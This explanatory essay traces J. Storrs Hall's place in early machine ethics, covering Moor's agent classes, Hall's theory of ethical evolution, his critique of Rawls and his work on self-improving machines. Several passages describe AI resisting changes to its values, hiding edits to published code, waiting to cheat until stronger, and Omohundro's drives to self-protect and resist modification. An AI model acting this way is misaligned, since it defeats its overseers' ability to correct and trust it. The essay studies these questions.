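# J. Storrs Hall and the founding literature of machine ethics

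## What was early machine ethics, and where did Hall stand in it?

Machine ethics is the study of how to give machines ethical principles, or ways of finding them, to guide their behaviour. It became an academic field in the 2000s, mostly through the work of philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Two of its founding books are *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and *Machine Ethics* (2011), an anthology that the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson edited for Cambridge University Press.

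J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, came to the subject from outside that circle. In 2000 he put an essay on the web, "Ethics for Machines", arguing that machines would need consciences and could become morally better than people. In 2011 the Andersons printed it in the opening part of their anthology.

### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

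Anderson and Anderson begin *Machine Ethics* by distinguishing their subject from the ethics of people who use machines. The ethics of machine use is a branch of applied human ethics that treats the machine as a tool and makes its user responsible for preventing misuse. Machine ethics gives the machine itself principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets, so that it can act responsibly on its own decisions.

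The distinction matters in practice because of autonomy, by which the Andersons mean that a machine runs much of the time without human intervention. They compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers around the room, with a Roomba, which moves by itself. A Roomba would be no more convenient than an ordinary vacuum cleaner if someone had to approve every turn. If people want the benefit of leaving a machine alone, the safeguards have to be built into it.

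How hard it is to make a machine behave ethically depends on the machine. Even a bank's cash dispenser raises ethical questions. It should not pay the wrong person, it should limit the damage if it does, and it should keep the customer's business private. Its designers can settle these questions while designing it, because they can list in advance everything it might do. Designers of a robot that looks after old people cannot make such a list. The Andersons describe a demonstration video in which a simple reminder robot asks a woman to show it her empty pillbox and then lectures her on taking her medicine, while a relative watches over the internet, possibly without her knowledge. Later she has guests and sends the robot away, and it answers, "You don't love me anymore." Nobody had intended the robot to be paternalistic, prying or manipulative.

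Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, give another reason why engineers' good intentions will not be enough. Hundreds of people in different companies may work on parts of one system, possibly without any of them fully understanding how the whole will respond to new inputs. Hall had made much the same observation in *Ethics for Machines*. He wrote that responsibility had so far rested with the designer or operator, but that machines were coming whose behaviour would emerge from many people's decisions and eventually from those of other machines.

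### Moor's classes of agent

"An ethical machine" can mean several things, and the field took its vocabulary for them from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. He published his classification of four kinds of agent in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which has no ethics built into it but reduces the demand for enslaved boys to ride in races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when its principles conflict. Moor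 had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three built-in laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements over a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), with normal adult humans as the standard example.

In their summary of Moor in the anthology, the Andersons count the classes of agents a little differently. They start at a lower level, with "normative agents" such as a theorem-proving program, which people can judge only by how well it does its job, and they treat full agents as a further class beyond the four.

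Moor advised the field to aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thought implicit ones were not enough and full ones might never exist. In his phrase, explicit agents act from ethics, while implicit ones act only according to it, though he conceded that the difference may sometimes be one of degree.

Moor answered the objection that ethics requires consciousness by pointing out that a chess program plays chess without it, because the program receives the right information and processes it well. He gave a similar answer about free will. People are commonly thought to need it to overcome a weak or selfish nature, but nobody has to build a robot with such a nature. The objection he took most seriously was that computers lacked common sense. Anderson and Anderson report that the philosopher Steve Torrance disagreed with Moor's openness about future machines, arguing that only organic beings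 are genuinely sentient and only sentient beings can be subjects of moral concern or appraisal. Torrance's argument is against machines as full agents. It leaves Moor's recommendation largely unaffected, since explicit agents do not need the disputed qualities.

Allen and his co-authors avoided the problem in a similar way. They disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, and they defined the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, which did not depend on the answer. They called such a system an artificial moral agent, meaning a computer system or robot that takes moral considerations into account in its decisions.

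Moor's scheme has lasted. He presented it to general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and Czyszczoń (2025) was still testing it against the European Union's AI Act.

### Top-down and bottom-up approaches

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, described two basic approaches to building an explicit agent. A top-down designer picks an ethical theory and programs it in. The theory may be utilitarianism, which would have the machine aim for the greatest happiness overall, or a set of duties such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws. A bottom-up designer gives the system goals or standards and lets it learn or evolve behaviour that meets them.

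Duties can conflict, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. Utilitarianism avoids that conflict but requires a calculation with no natural end, because the consequences of an action continue indefinitely. Any top-down system also needs considerable knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of its own actions before its theory is useful. For bottom-up methods, Allen and colleagues thought that imitating child development might be the most practicable route, but they noted that this process does not reliably produce moral people.

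Wallach describes an early experiment in which the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, a purely bottom-up system, on 22 short cases. "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" was labeled permissible, and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" was not. The network then sorted another 38 cases fairly well, though it was sensitive to details of its training set, such as the killer's sex. It could not give a principle or rationale for any of its verdicts. Susan Leigh Anderson considers this a serious gap because she holds that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its actions by a principle they find intuitively acceptable.

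Susan Anderson, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen tried to have a learning system derive an ethical principle. Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The top-down part was a list of three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. For each option, they scored every duty from −2 (badly violated) to +2 (fully satisfied), which gave 18 possible cases of the dilemma. They gave the program four of these cases with the ethicists' answers, and it induced a rule that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a large benefit.

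So a machine could learn an ethical rule and state it. But the demonstration covered only one type of dilemma, in a branch of ethics that the team had chosen because its experts mostly agree.

### From a phrase to a field

Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics* credits the phrase to the science writer Mitchell Waldrop, who used it in "A Question of Responsibility", a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*. Waldrop reasoned that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and that perhaps the world therefore needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He saw a hint of how to do it in programs whose reasoning was controlled by a hierarchy of goals. But no field formed around the phrase right away, and the name was still not settled two decades later. Wallach preferred "machine morality", partly for the alliteration, and mentioned "artificial morality"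 and "computational ethics" as alternatives. Moor wrote "robot ethics" and said he was not committed to any term.

Work on machine ethics in the 1990s was scattered. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson tried to develop virtuous robots for virtual games, and Allen and colleagues date the practical attempts from this book. James Gips's "Towards the Ethical Robot" appeared in 1995 as a chapter in a collection called *Android Epistemology*. In 2000, Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in a journal of experimental and theoretical AI. The paper introduced the Moral Turing Test, a variant of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more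 often than chance would predict. The three philosophers recognized that this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly. Hall's essay also went up on the web in 2000.

Researchers began to meet and publish together on machine ethics in the middle of the decade. The Andersons and Armen presented a paper called "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in San Jose in 2004, and the following year they chaired a symposium on the subject. It was one of eight that the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, held in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. The contributions included an early version of the Andersons' duty-learning model, a method for mechanising deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), Guarini's network and a tool for analysing cases and rules. The Andersons also edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics, published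 in July 2006, which included Moor's classification and the article by Allen, Wallach and Smit.

Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines* in 2009 and advertised it as the first book on building artificial moral agents. The Cambridge anthology of 2011 collected much of the earlier work in five parts, which cover the nature of machine ethics, its importance, the issues it raises, the approaches to it and its future.

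### Hall among the futurists

Hall had a different kind of career. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a mathematics degree from Drew University in 1976, work as a systems programmer, and a post as a computer systems architect at Rutgers University from 1985 to 1997. Rutgers gave him a doctorate in computer science in 1994 for a thesis on associative processing, a kind of parallel computing in which the machine finds data by content instead of by address. In 1998 he became a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto, and in 2009–2010 he was president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. His best-known invention is "utility fog", an imagined material made of swarming microscopic robots. In those years he also spoke at a conference of Alcor, the cryonics organisation, and at the 2007 Singularity Summit, where he discussed revising Asimov's laws.

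Most of the founders held university posts in philosophy or computing, with exceptions such as Iva Smit, an independent consultant with a doctorate in psychology. The founders were wary of speculation. "We're not futurists," wrote Allen, Wallach and Smit, who wanted to start from driverless trains and hospital robots and work forward in small steps.

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted a paper about machines far more intelligent than people to the 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) proposed designing these machines' motives around the long-term happiness of all humans and called for a political movement to regulate them. The organisers rejected the paper but invited him to show a poster. In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the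 accepted work approached implementation almost entirely through logic and left out prospects such as near-total unemployment. He added that a well-known writer on AI ethics had also had a paper on such issues rejected. Hibbard was writing as a disappointed author, and the programme was a little more varied than he allowed (one paper was about what statistics could do for ethics). Still, Hall's essay also discussed future machines more intelligent than people, and its subject was closer to that of Hibbard's paper than to those of the papers the symposium accepted.

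Yet within a year Hall was taking part in the founders' academic circles. In July 2006 he spoke on self-improving AI at a conference at Dartmouth, Moor's university, and that year he also had a chapter in *Nanoethics*, a collection that Moor co-edited. On 10 December he and Wallach both lectured at a colloquium in Florida on the law of future non-human persons. The published version of Hall's *Ethics for Machines* lecture identifies him as being from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. In his talk, Wallach included Hall in a short list of "key players" who had explicitly addressed how to implement machine morality, along with Danielson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. By the end of the month Hall had also given a talk called "On Machine Ethics" to the American Philosophical Association. In 2007 he published an article in *Minds and Machines*,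 a journal that Moor was editing by 2009.

So the founders knew who Hall was, which partly explains an invitation but not the place they gave him. His curriculum vitae calls the essay "one of the seminal works" of machine ethics, but that is weak evidence. The anthology's opening part, on the nature of the field, has only three contributors: Moor, whose classes everyone used; Susan Leigh Anderson, who co-edited the book; and Hall, a nanotechnologist whose essay had first appeared on the web. This leaves the question of what the Andersons found in the essay that earned it a place there.

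## What did Hall's "Ethics for Machines" argue in 2000?

Hall tried out the argument on other futurists before he published it. In May 2000 he led a session called "Machine Rights" at a weekend gathering in Palo Alto about the point at which machines would overtake human intelligence. The notes for his session, printed in the Foresight Institute's programme, *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), begin with the problem that philosophers and psychologists could not agree on what ethics is, so it was hard to see how anyone could program it into a machine. They also mention a "new theory of moral epistemology" that might help. Hall set out this theory in the finished essay and based his case for machine consciences on it.

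### Why rules to protect people would fail

Hall defines a machine by its behaviour, meaning what it does given what it senses. This definition is broad enough to include both computer programs and the US government, in which an official recognises that a case fits the "if" part of a rule and the law, rather than the official, determines what happens next. Hall adds that individual men controlled the governments that murdered millions in the twentieth century, while the liberal democracies, which ran more like autonomous machines, were much less evil. The comparison is crude, since democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways, but it helps explain why machines outside any one person's control did not in themselves alarm him.

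Hall then notes that between 1950 and 2000 the processing power a given sum could buy had grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, or roughly a billionfold overall. If the trend continued, he predicts, computer parts would shrink to the size of molecules within a few decades, and cheap robots would eventually be able to do anything a person could. Stationary computers would probably reach human intelligence a little before robots did. Much more intelligent machines would follow soon afterwards, and people would become "the lower-order creatures".

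Hall wanted to give machines an ethics that would be as valuable to them as to people, so that they would have their own reasons for keeping it. He thought that programming them to treat people as a special case, as Asimov did in his stories, would fail because a mind smarter than its makers would find the loopholes, reinterpret the instruction or reprogram itself. Such a mind would probably also want to build smarter robots. In the session notes, these machines are compared to corporations, which hire the best minds available to get around the tax laws.

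The comparison with tax is weaker than it looks. A corporation searches for loopholes because taxes reduce its profit. A machine would have a motive to get around a rule protecting people only if it had a goal that the rule obstructed. If its goal were to keep people safe, more intelligence would just make it better at protecting them. Hall has a good argument against adding a rule to a machine that has other purposes, but not against building a machine to care about people from the start. A conscience, as he describes it, is closer to building in that care than to adding a rule.

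### Ethical evolution

Hall takes the human conscience as his model and compares it to grammar. Children pick up the grammar of their native language without studying it, because their brains have an inborn structure that prepares them to learn certain kinds of language. He thinks people learn morals in the same way. They inherit an "ethical instinct", a readiness to learn and obey rules, and their culture supplies the rules in the form of a moral code. Moral codes differ between cultures, as languages do, but only within the limits the instinct sets. Hall traces the idea of a moral sense to Adam Smith and the other philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, and he says the comparison with language was already fairly common in moral philosophy.

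In language, it matters little whether people say "red" or "rouge", as long as they agree. Moral rules differ from rules of grammar because they get people to do things they would not otherwise do, including things against their own interest. Hall's explanation starts from situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two people can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both cheat they get 1 each, but a lone cheat gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each person gets more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two people who follow their own interest will end up with 1 each. If both felt bound to obey a rule against cheating, they would get 3 each.

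Hall gives another reason why obeying rules blindly could be beneficial. Before science, people did not understand many of the effects of their actions, especially the long-term ones. A rule could therefore seem senseless and still do a group a lot of good.

Hall suggests that the rules could even have appeared at random, without anyone knowing which would work, as long as the groups with better ones grew, conquered their neighbours or attracted imitators. If the rules were beneficial on average, genes for "follow the rules, and kill those who break them" would also spread. In this theory, which he calls ethical evolution, moral codes evolve because obeying them, against individual interest and common sense, tends to make societies prosper, meaning that they become more numerous, more enviable, militarily stronger and better at spreading their ideas.

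If Hall is right, every moral code will contain some useless rules that have survived alongside the useful ones, much as genomes carry harmless mutations. His theory also implies that people will feel right and wrong are deeper and more universal than they are, because people would not follow a rule against their own interests for generations if it felt optional. Where resources are not too scarce, codes will tend to include more and more people, since groups that can unify their codes gain in trade and security.

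Hall says the theory is neither absolutist nor relativist. There is no absolute right and wrong, just as there is no perfect animal, only animals suited to particular niches. But a culture does not make a code good merely by adopting it, since some codes serve their societies badly and selection favors codes that serve them better. He also places the theory between deontology and consequentialism. People follow the rules in their heads regardless of results, as deontologists think they should, but the results shape the code over time, which is closer to consequentialism.

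Hall draws a conservative conclusion from this. He expects that people would do worse if they dropped their inherited rules and tried to do whatever was best for society, because "the codes are smarter than the people are". They would begin by "fixing" the code to suit their own interests. Hall blames this kind of confidence for some catastrophes, including certain experiments with socialism. He allows that computer simulations might one day help people judge moral rules scientifically.

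Hall only sketches this theory and does not trace any particular rule through history to show that it spread because it helped the society that had it. The theory also makes his own project look risky, because if people are bad at redesigning their own codes, they may also be bad at designing one for machines.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance, with robots

Hall tests ethical evolution against a rival, the theory of justice that the philosopher John Rawls published in 1971. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know what their place in it would be. This "veil of ignorance" prevents them from choosing rules that favour themselves. Rawls thought they would choose cautiously, picking the society whose worst-off members did best.

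Hall calls this strategy minimax (philosophers usually write "maximin") and considers it a logical mistake. Planning for the worst makes sense if an opponent is going to give you the worst place. In Rawls's model, as Hall reads it, places are assigned at random, so the chooser should go by expected value, which is the average value of the places weighted by the chance of getting each one. Suppose everyone in one society has a life worth 50, while in another nine people in ten have lives worth 100 and the tenth has a life worth 40. Someone planning for the worst would pick the first society, because 50 is more than 40, but someone going by expected value would pick the second, which scores 94.

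Hall's charge of a logical mistake is too strong. Rawls meant the veil to hide the odds as well, and did not say that the choosers had an equal chance of each place. One of his reasons for caution was that they could not calculate an expected value. There is a real dispute about whether they should then treat every place as equally likely, and the economist John Harsanyi had been arguing since the 1950s that they should. Hall mentions that Rawls tried to justify his choice in the revised edition, but says only that the attempt seemed unsuccessful to him.

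Hall had a practical reason for "picking on Rawls". Some futurists, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, were counting on redistribution to feed people once robots did all the work, and Rawls was the usual philosophical authority for redistribution. Hall expected ultraintelligent machines to reject any theory that was both flawed and obviously rigged to benefit humans.

He then asks what happens if the chooser might turn out to be one of the robots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred people live without robots and their lives are worth 50 each. Three hundred robot servants would raise that to 80. If the robots feel nothing and have no sense of right and wrong, the chooser could not turn out to be one of them, and so will want them. But if the robots are moral agents with lives worth 10 each, the chooser could be any of 400 individuals whose lives are worth 27.5 on average, and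 the society without robots is the better bet.

From cases like this, Hall infers that on Rawls's model it would never be right to give a mindless household robot a moral sense. He reaches the opposite conclusion about what he calls robotic demigods, which would be wiser and better than people in every way. A chooser might be one of the demigods, and they would improve life for everyone else, so perhaps people have a duty to create them.

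Neither result is as general as Hall makes it sound. A robot with a moral sense lowers the average only if its life is worse than the average, and a robot that mows lawns might enjoy the work. The method can also reject a world in which nobody loses. In the example, the people gain 30 points each and the robots' lives have some value, but the average still falls. Hall doubts that the veil would work in a world of group minds, uploaded humans and robots of every grade, where being a moral agent is a matter of degree. He concludes that most earlier theories assumed a single, generic human kind of moral agent and are not much use when that assumption fails.

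### A duty to build our moral superiors?

Hall thinks ethical evolution does better here because real moral codes already recognise degrees. Children have limited rights and reduced responsibilities, which change gradually as they grow up. Even dogs seem to have some sense of right and wrong. Hall also applies the theory to corporations. He argues that it is probably moral for them to exist because Western societies have been considerably more dynamic since they had them. But corporations lack "ethical organs" to make them learn and obey standards that go against their interests, and he thinks it would be stupid to build "superhuman sociopaths" with the same defect.

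If the theory is right, machines would eventually evolve consciences without help. Before that, many societies of AIs would die out because they wasted too much time fighting each other, and Hall did not want to wait. He wanted people to understand their own moral sense in enough technical detail to build something like it into machines. Machines as smart as people would then see the need for morality and thank their makers for it.

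This last step has a gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both people can understand that the rule against cheating benefits them, and each can still gain by breaking it. That is why Hall thinks humans needed an instinct as well as intelligence. A machine could likewise agree that a society of AIs needs consciences but prefer not to have one itself. For Hall's plan to work, the conscience must also make the machine want to keep it, or other machines must be able to punish those that remove it.

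Hall ends by claiming that if people can create machines that exceed them morally as well as intellectually, they have a duty to do so. One of his arguments uses his own theory of ethical evolution, in which the general good of a society is its "fitness or dynamism". He says a society that included "superethical" machines would be stronger and more dynamic. He also says he could defend this claim at length, but he doesn't.

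Even if the claim is true, vitality is a strange measure of goodness. If machines replaced people and their society grew faster and spread further, it would score higher than ours. Hall also lists slavery among the ways viable codes give people unequal moral standing. If a society's success is the only test, the codes of successful slave societies were good. Anyone who rejects that conclusion is judging codes by some other standard, which Hall does not identify in the essay.

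Peter Voss, who had led the session on runaway AI at the May gathering, made a related complaint in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, on the Foresight Institute's website. He wrote that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified his underlying goal of "group dynamism", and had confused description with prescription. He also objected that Hall condemned self-interest and common sense, rejected the possibility of deriving morality by reason, and ignored the importance of high-level intelligence and consciousness to morality. In an interview quoted in *superlative summary* (2007), a blog post hostile to this circle of futurists, Voss said that discovering the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended rational selfishness, had felt like "coming home".

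Hall has a good answer on self-interest. He wrote that moral rules go against people's *perceived* self-interest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that people who obey such rules can end up better off by their own standards. On consciousness, he had argued that nobody understood it well enough to base moral distinctions on it, and that it was safer to treat anything that acted conscious as if it were. The complaint about definitions is only partly fair, since he does say what he means by a prosperous society. But Voss is right that he never justifies treating prosperity as the goal.

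Voss is also right about the difference between description and prescription, at least as it applies to Hall's first argument. If moral codes did spread because they made societies strong, that fact about the past would not oblige anyone to make societies stronger. The theory even predicts that people would feel bound by their rules whether or not they really were.

Hall's other argument for the duty avoids this problem because it starts from what people already value. If they want to preserve knowledge, art, liberty or the Earth's biosphere, he says, they should want guardians who will value these things more and look after them better. The theory then no longer has to produce a duty, only to help people build the guardians. But the argument now depends on whether the machines would value what people value. Hall mostly makes this true by definition, by calling the machines "our moral superiors".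 An engineer would need a way to tell a machine with better values from one with merely different values, and the essay does not offer one.

### The essay's sources and first readers

Hall wrote that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all", compared with 50 years of slow work on getting computers to understand language. His bibliography lists much of what there was. It includes the then-forthcoming paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser and three chapters from *Android Epistemology* (1995): Gips's, Umar Khan's "The Ethics of Autonomous Learning Systems" and "Alienable Rights" by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. It leaves out Danielson's *Artificial Morality*, though Danielson was also interested in games and virtue. Some of Hall's contemporaries were working on related questions. *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)* (Bryson, 2000), published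 in the proceedings of a symposium on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights", proposed a professional body to set ethical standards for people who build artificial people. Those standards were for the builders rather than the machines, so the paper does not contradict Hall's claim.

Hall knew of the early machine ethics literature but made little use of it, and he discussed none of those four works in his argument. He engaged mostly with philosophers, evolutionary theorists such as E. O. Wilson and Richard Dawkins, and futurists such as Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge.

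His first readers came from the futurist circle too. He thanked Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology and chaired the Foresight Institute, for comments on a draft. In June 2000 the Foresight Institute (2000) announced the final version with Drexler's strong recommendation and asked its readers whether Hall should expand it into a book. A reader found the essay on the institute's news site and sent it to the computer scientist Dave Farber, who passed it on to his mailing list on 2 July. Eight days later it reached Humanist, an academic list for computing in the humanities, in a digest by Cavalier and Tripathi (2000), *14.0107 ethical dilemmas, ethics for machines*. Readers of both lists saw the passage about machines "wiser *and morally superior*" to humans. Hall later wrote the book, *Beyond AI* (2007), which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall* describes as an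 outgrowth of the essay.

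## What did Hall argue about the ethics of self-improving machines?

Hall's 2000 essay gave machines a reason to approve of consciences but little reason to keep them. He took up this problem in a December 2006 lecture in Florida. The published lecture shares the essay's title, *Ethics for Machines*, but most of its argument is new. Hall developed that argument in *Beyond AI* (2007) and returned to the subject in the Andersons' 2011 anthology.

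### Why a machine cannot test its own values

Hall began the lecture by saying that artificial intelligence did not yet exist. A program could play chess or drive a car, but its programmers had done the learning behind that skill. He expected that within about ten years machines would learn for themselves and understand the world in ways their makers did not.

Hall argued that self-improving machines would pose a new ethical problem, which he explained with a simple model taken from chess programs. In this model, the machine uses a world model to predict the results of each possible action, scores how good those results are with a utility function, and takes the action with the best score. Hall admitted that real minds are too complicated to work this way, but he thought they approximate it.

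A machine can improve its world model as scientists improve their theories, by making predictions and comparing them with what happens, but it has no such test for its utility function. For example, a delivery robot that values only the number of parcels it delivers would judge a new utility function that also values pedestrian safety by that number alone. It would reject the new function if taking more care meant delivering fewer parcels.

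A machine that starts with good values would have no motive to change them, but Hall also worried about what happens as a mind's understanding grows. He said small children's morality is something like "mine, mine, mine", and adults judge with ideas that children do not have. A machine could similarly outgrow the concepts in its utility function. A machine told to protect people, for example, might one day have to decide whether a copy of someone's mind running on a computer was a person, and its makers might not have told it. Hall wanted machines to be capable of moral growth, but machines in his model cannot distinguish it from moral decay.

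None of this matters much unless machines can keep improving themselves, which many AI researchers doubted. They called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and could point to 50 years of learning programs that had stalled at a low level. In *Self-improving AI*, an article based on the seventh chapter of his book, Hall (2007) reviewed the arguments on both sides and found one about science most convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which could go on learning in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it doesn't show how fast the machines would improve.

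### Traits that should survive redesign

Hall had trained as a mathematician, and he borrowed the idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing that has it changes. Designers cannot predict everything a machine will value after many redesigns, but they can look for traits it is likely to keep and start it off with good versions of them. In the lecture, he proposed five such traits and said there might be others.

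The first trait is love of knowledge. A machine will get more of whatever it wants if it can better predict the results of its actions, so it has no reason to make itself less curious. Hall mentioned that Socrates supposedly thought knowledge was the key to good and evil, but Hall said it was surely not the only key. The case for this trait's survival is strong, but its connection with good behaviour is loose, because knowledge also helps people do harm, as chemistry helps a poisoner.

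Hall expected self-interest to survive for a different reason, competition between designs. Until now, engineers have chosen which machines to copy based on how well they worked, which is how steam engines led to petrol engines and jets. Once AIs help to design new technology, an AI that tries to get its own ideas into the next generation will have an advantage over one that only carries out people's ideas. Machines will then become self-interested, as animals did. Hall said this was simply going to happen, so people might as well take account of it.

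### The moral ladder

Hall drew on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod to argue that a self-interested machine might still behave well. In the early 1980s Axelrod published the results of tournaments in which small computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Programs that did well had more copies in the next generation. Cheating always scores higher in a single game, but populations of cooperators emerged over many generations.

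Hall was struck by how nicer strategies emerged. In many cases, the strategy that spread was only slightly nicer than the average of those around it, and once it was common, a slightly nicer one could follow. The later strategies would have been "eaten alive" if they had arrived early, among the cheats. Hall called this sequence the moral ladder.

He gave no figures in the lecture, but the usual payoffs show how the first step works. Players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is a 0.9 chance after each round that the same two players will meet again, a match lasts ten rounds on average. A constant defector always cheats, while a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

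| Average score per match | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 30 |

A tit-for-tat player alone among constant defectors gets nothing in the first round of each match and 1 in every later round. It averages 9, while the defectors average 10 against each other, so it will die out. But tit-for-tat players average 30 when they meet each other. If a small group of them plays a fraction *p* of its games within the group, its members average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is greater than 10 once *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Since the group is small, the defectors still play almost entirely against each other and average about 10, so the group will grow.

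Unconditional cooperators could not have started this. They get nothing from defectors, so a small group of them would have to play more than a third of their matches with each other to average more than 10 per match, and any defector that met them would average 50. They are much safer once tit-for-tat is common. If players sometimes cheat by mistake, some forgiveness even becomes an advantage, because two strict tit-for-tat players can keep punishing each other for a single error.

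Hall proposed telling the machine all this at the start, so that it would not have to learn it by cheating and suffering the consequences. The machine would know that its best chance of flourishing in any population was to be a little nicer than everyone else, and it would look for others that knew this too.

The arithmetic depends on the players meeting repeatedly and being able to retaliate. If the chance of another round falls below one half, a defector among tit-for-tat players will do better than they do. Against a partner who has no choice but to keep cooperating, a defector gets 5 in every round, which averages 50 per match, compared with 30 for cooperating. A machine that understood the moral ladder would understand this too. It would have a good reason to cooperate with its equals, but the game would give it no reason to cooperate with anyone too weak to retaliate.

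### Open source code and long horizons

Cooperators have to be able to find each other, and cheats can pretend to be cooperative. Hall thought AIs could solve this problem better than people do by publishing the source code of their utility functions. Other AIs could then read their motives directly, and they would not have to reveal what they knew. An AI that could guarantee its trustworthiness in this way would get into cooperative groups sooner, so Hall expected it to keep the ability.

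In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall connects such guarantees with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A being that is extremely good at predicting people offers someone a glass box containing a thousand dollars and a closed box. The closed box contains a million dollars if the being predicted that the person would leave the glass box alone, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place when the person chooses, which makes taking both boxes tempting, but the people who get the million are those who have somehow bound themselves not to. Hall thinks strong emotions evolved partly to bind people in this way. Pursuing an attacker may do a victim more harm than good, but attackers are less likely to strike if they know their victims will want revenge regardless of the consequences. Published code could serve the same purpose without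 anger.

A self-improving AI could edit its utility function after publishing it. Hall comes close to stating this problem himself when he remarks that emotions would guarantee nothing in such an AI, because it could always edit them out. Other machines would need to keep checking that the published code was really the code in control, which would require continuing access to the machine. Some machines, such as Guarini's neural network, have no readable utility function to publish.

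The last trait in the lecture is a long planning horizon. Hall recalled in *Ethics for Machines* that early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, so they might capture a pawn with the queen without seeing that they would lose her on the next move. A machine that looks further ahead does better at almost anything, so it should want to keep looking further. Hall thought this would also make it more honest, especially among other intelligent machines, which would be more likely to find out if it cheated. It would not have to foresee how they would find out, because it could learn "honesty is the best policy" as a general rule about how the world tends to work.

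In the book he adds that AIs may have no fixed lifespan, and that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". But a machine that plans far ahead could also wait to cheat, behaving perfectly for ten years if it expected to be much stronger than its neighbours by then.

### Would smarter machines be better ones?

In *Beyond AI*, Hall uses the invariants to support a broader claim, that people have become morally better mainly because they have become smarter. He says human genes have hardly changed in 40,000 years, but people once lived in small tribes, more or less constantly at war, and now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. He credits better ideas for the change. He argues that because AIs will consist entirely of human ideas, their makers can choose the best ones.

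He expects AIs to have other advantages. Human babies start out selfish because they have to be ready for the nastiest society they might be born into, but an AI could start out nice and learn selfishness only if it needed to. It could also copy the experience of earlier AIs, and it would not need the human instinct for rank. Hall blames that instinct for the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which ordinary people were willing to torture strangers because a scientist told them to.

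Hall's evidence linking intelligence to goodness is weaker. He points out that criminals have lower IQs on average, and he cites World Bank figures from 2006 on the sources of national wealth. Rich countries had $439,063 of wealth per person, compared with $7,532 in poor countries. Of the rich countries' figure, $353,339 was intangible, meaning mostly people's education and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. These figures fit the idea that a society does well if most of its members are honest. They do not show that each member does best by being honest, because a thief in a rich country also has more to steal. Clever people usually have better legal ways to make money, which may explain why they commit less crime without any difference in their values.

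The book's list of invariants differs slightly from the lecture's. Hall now includes intelligence itself, knowledge of economics and game theory, and the absence of violent emotions. He reasons that a machine that had never felt a berserk rage would be unlikely to consider one an improvement.

### The harmful traits that would also survive

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, reached a more worrying conclusion from a similar starting point. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) was published the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. It argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them. They would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, and almost all of them would try to protect their utility functions from modification.

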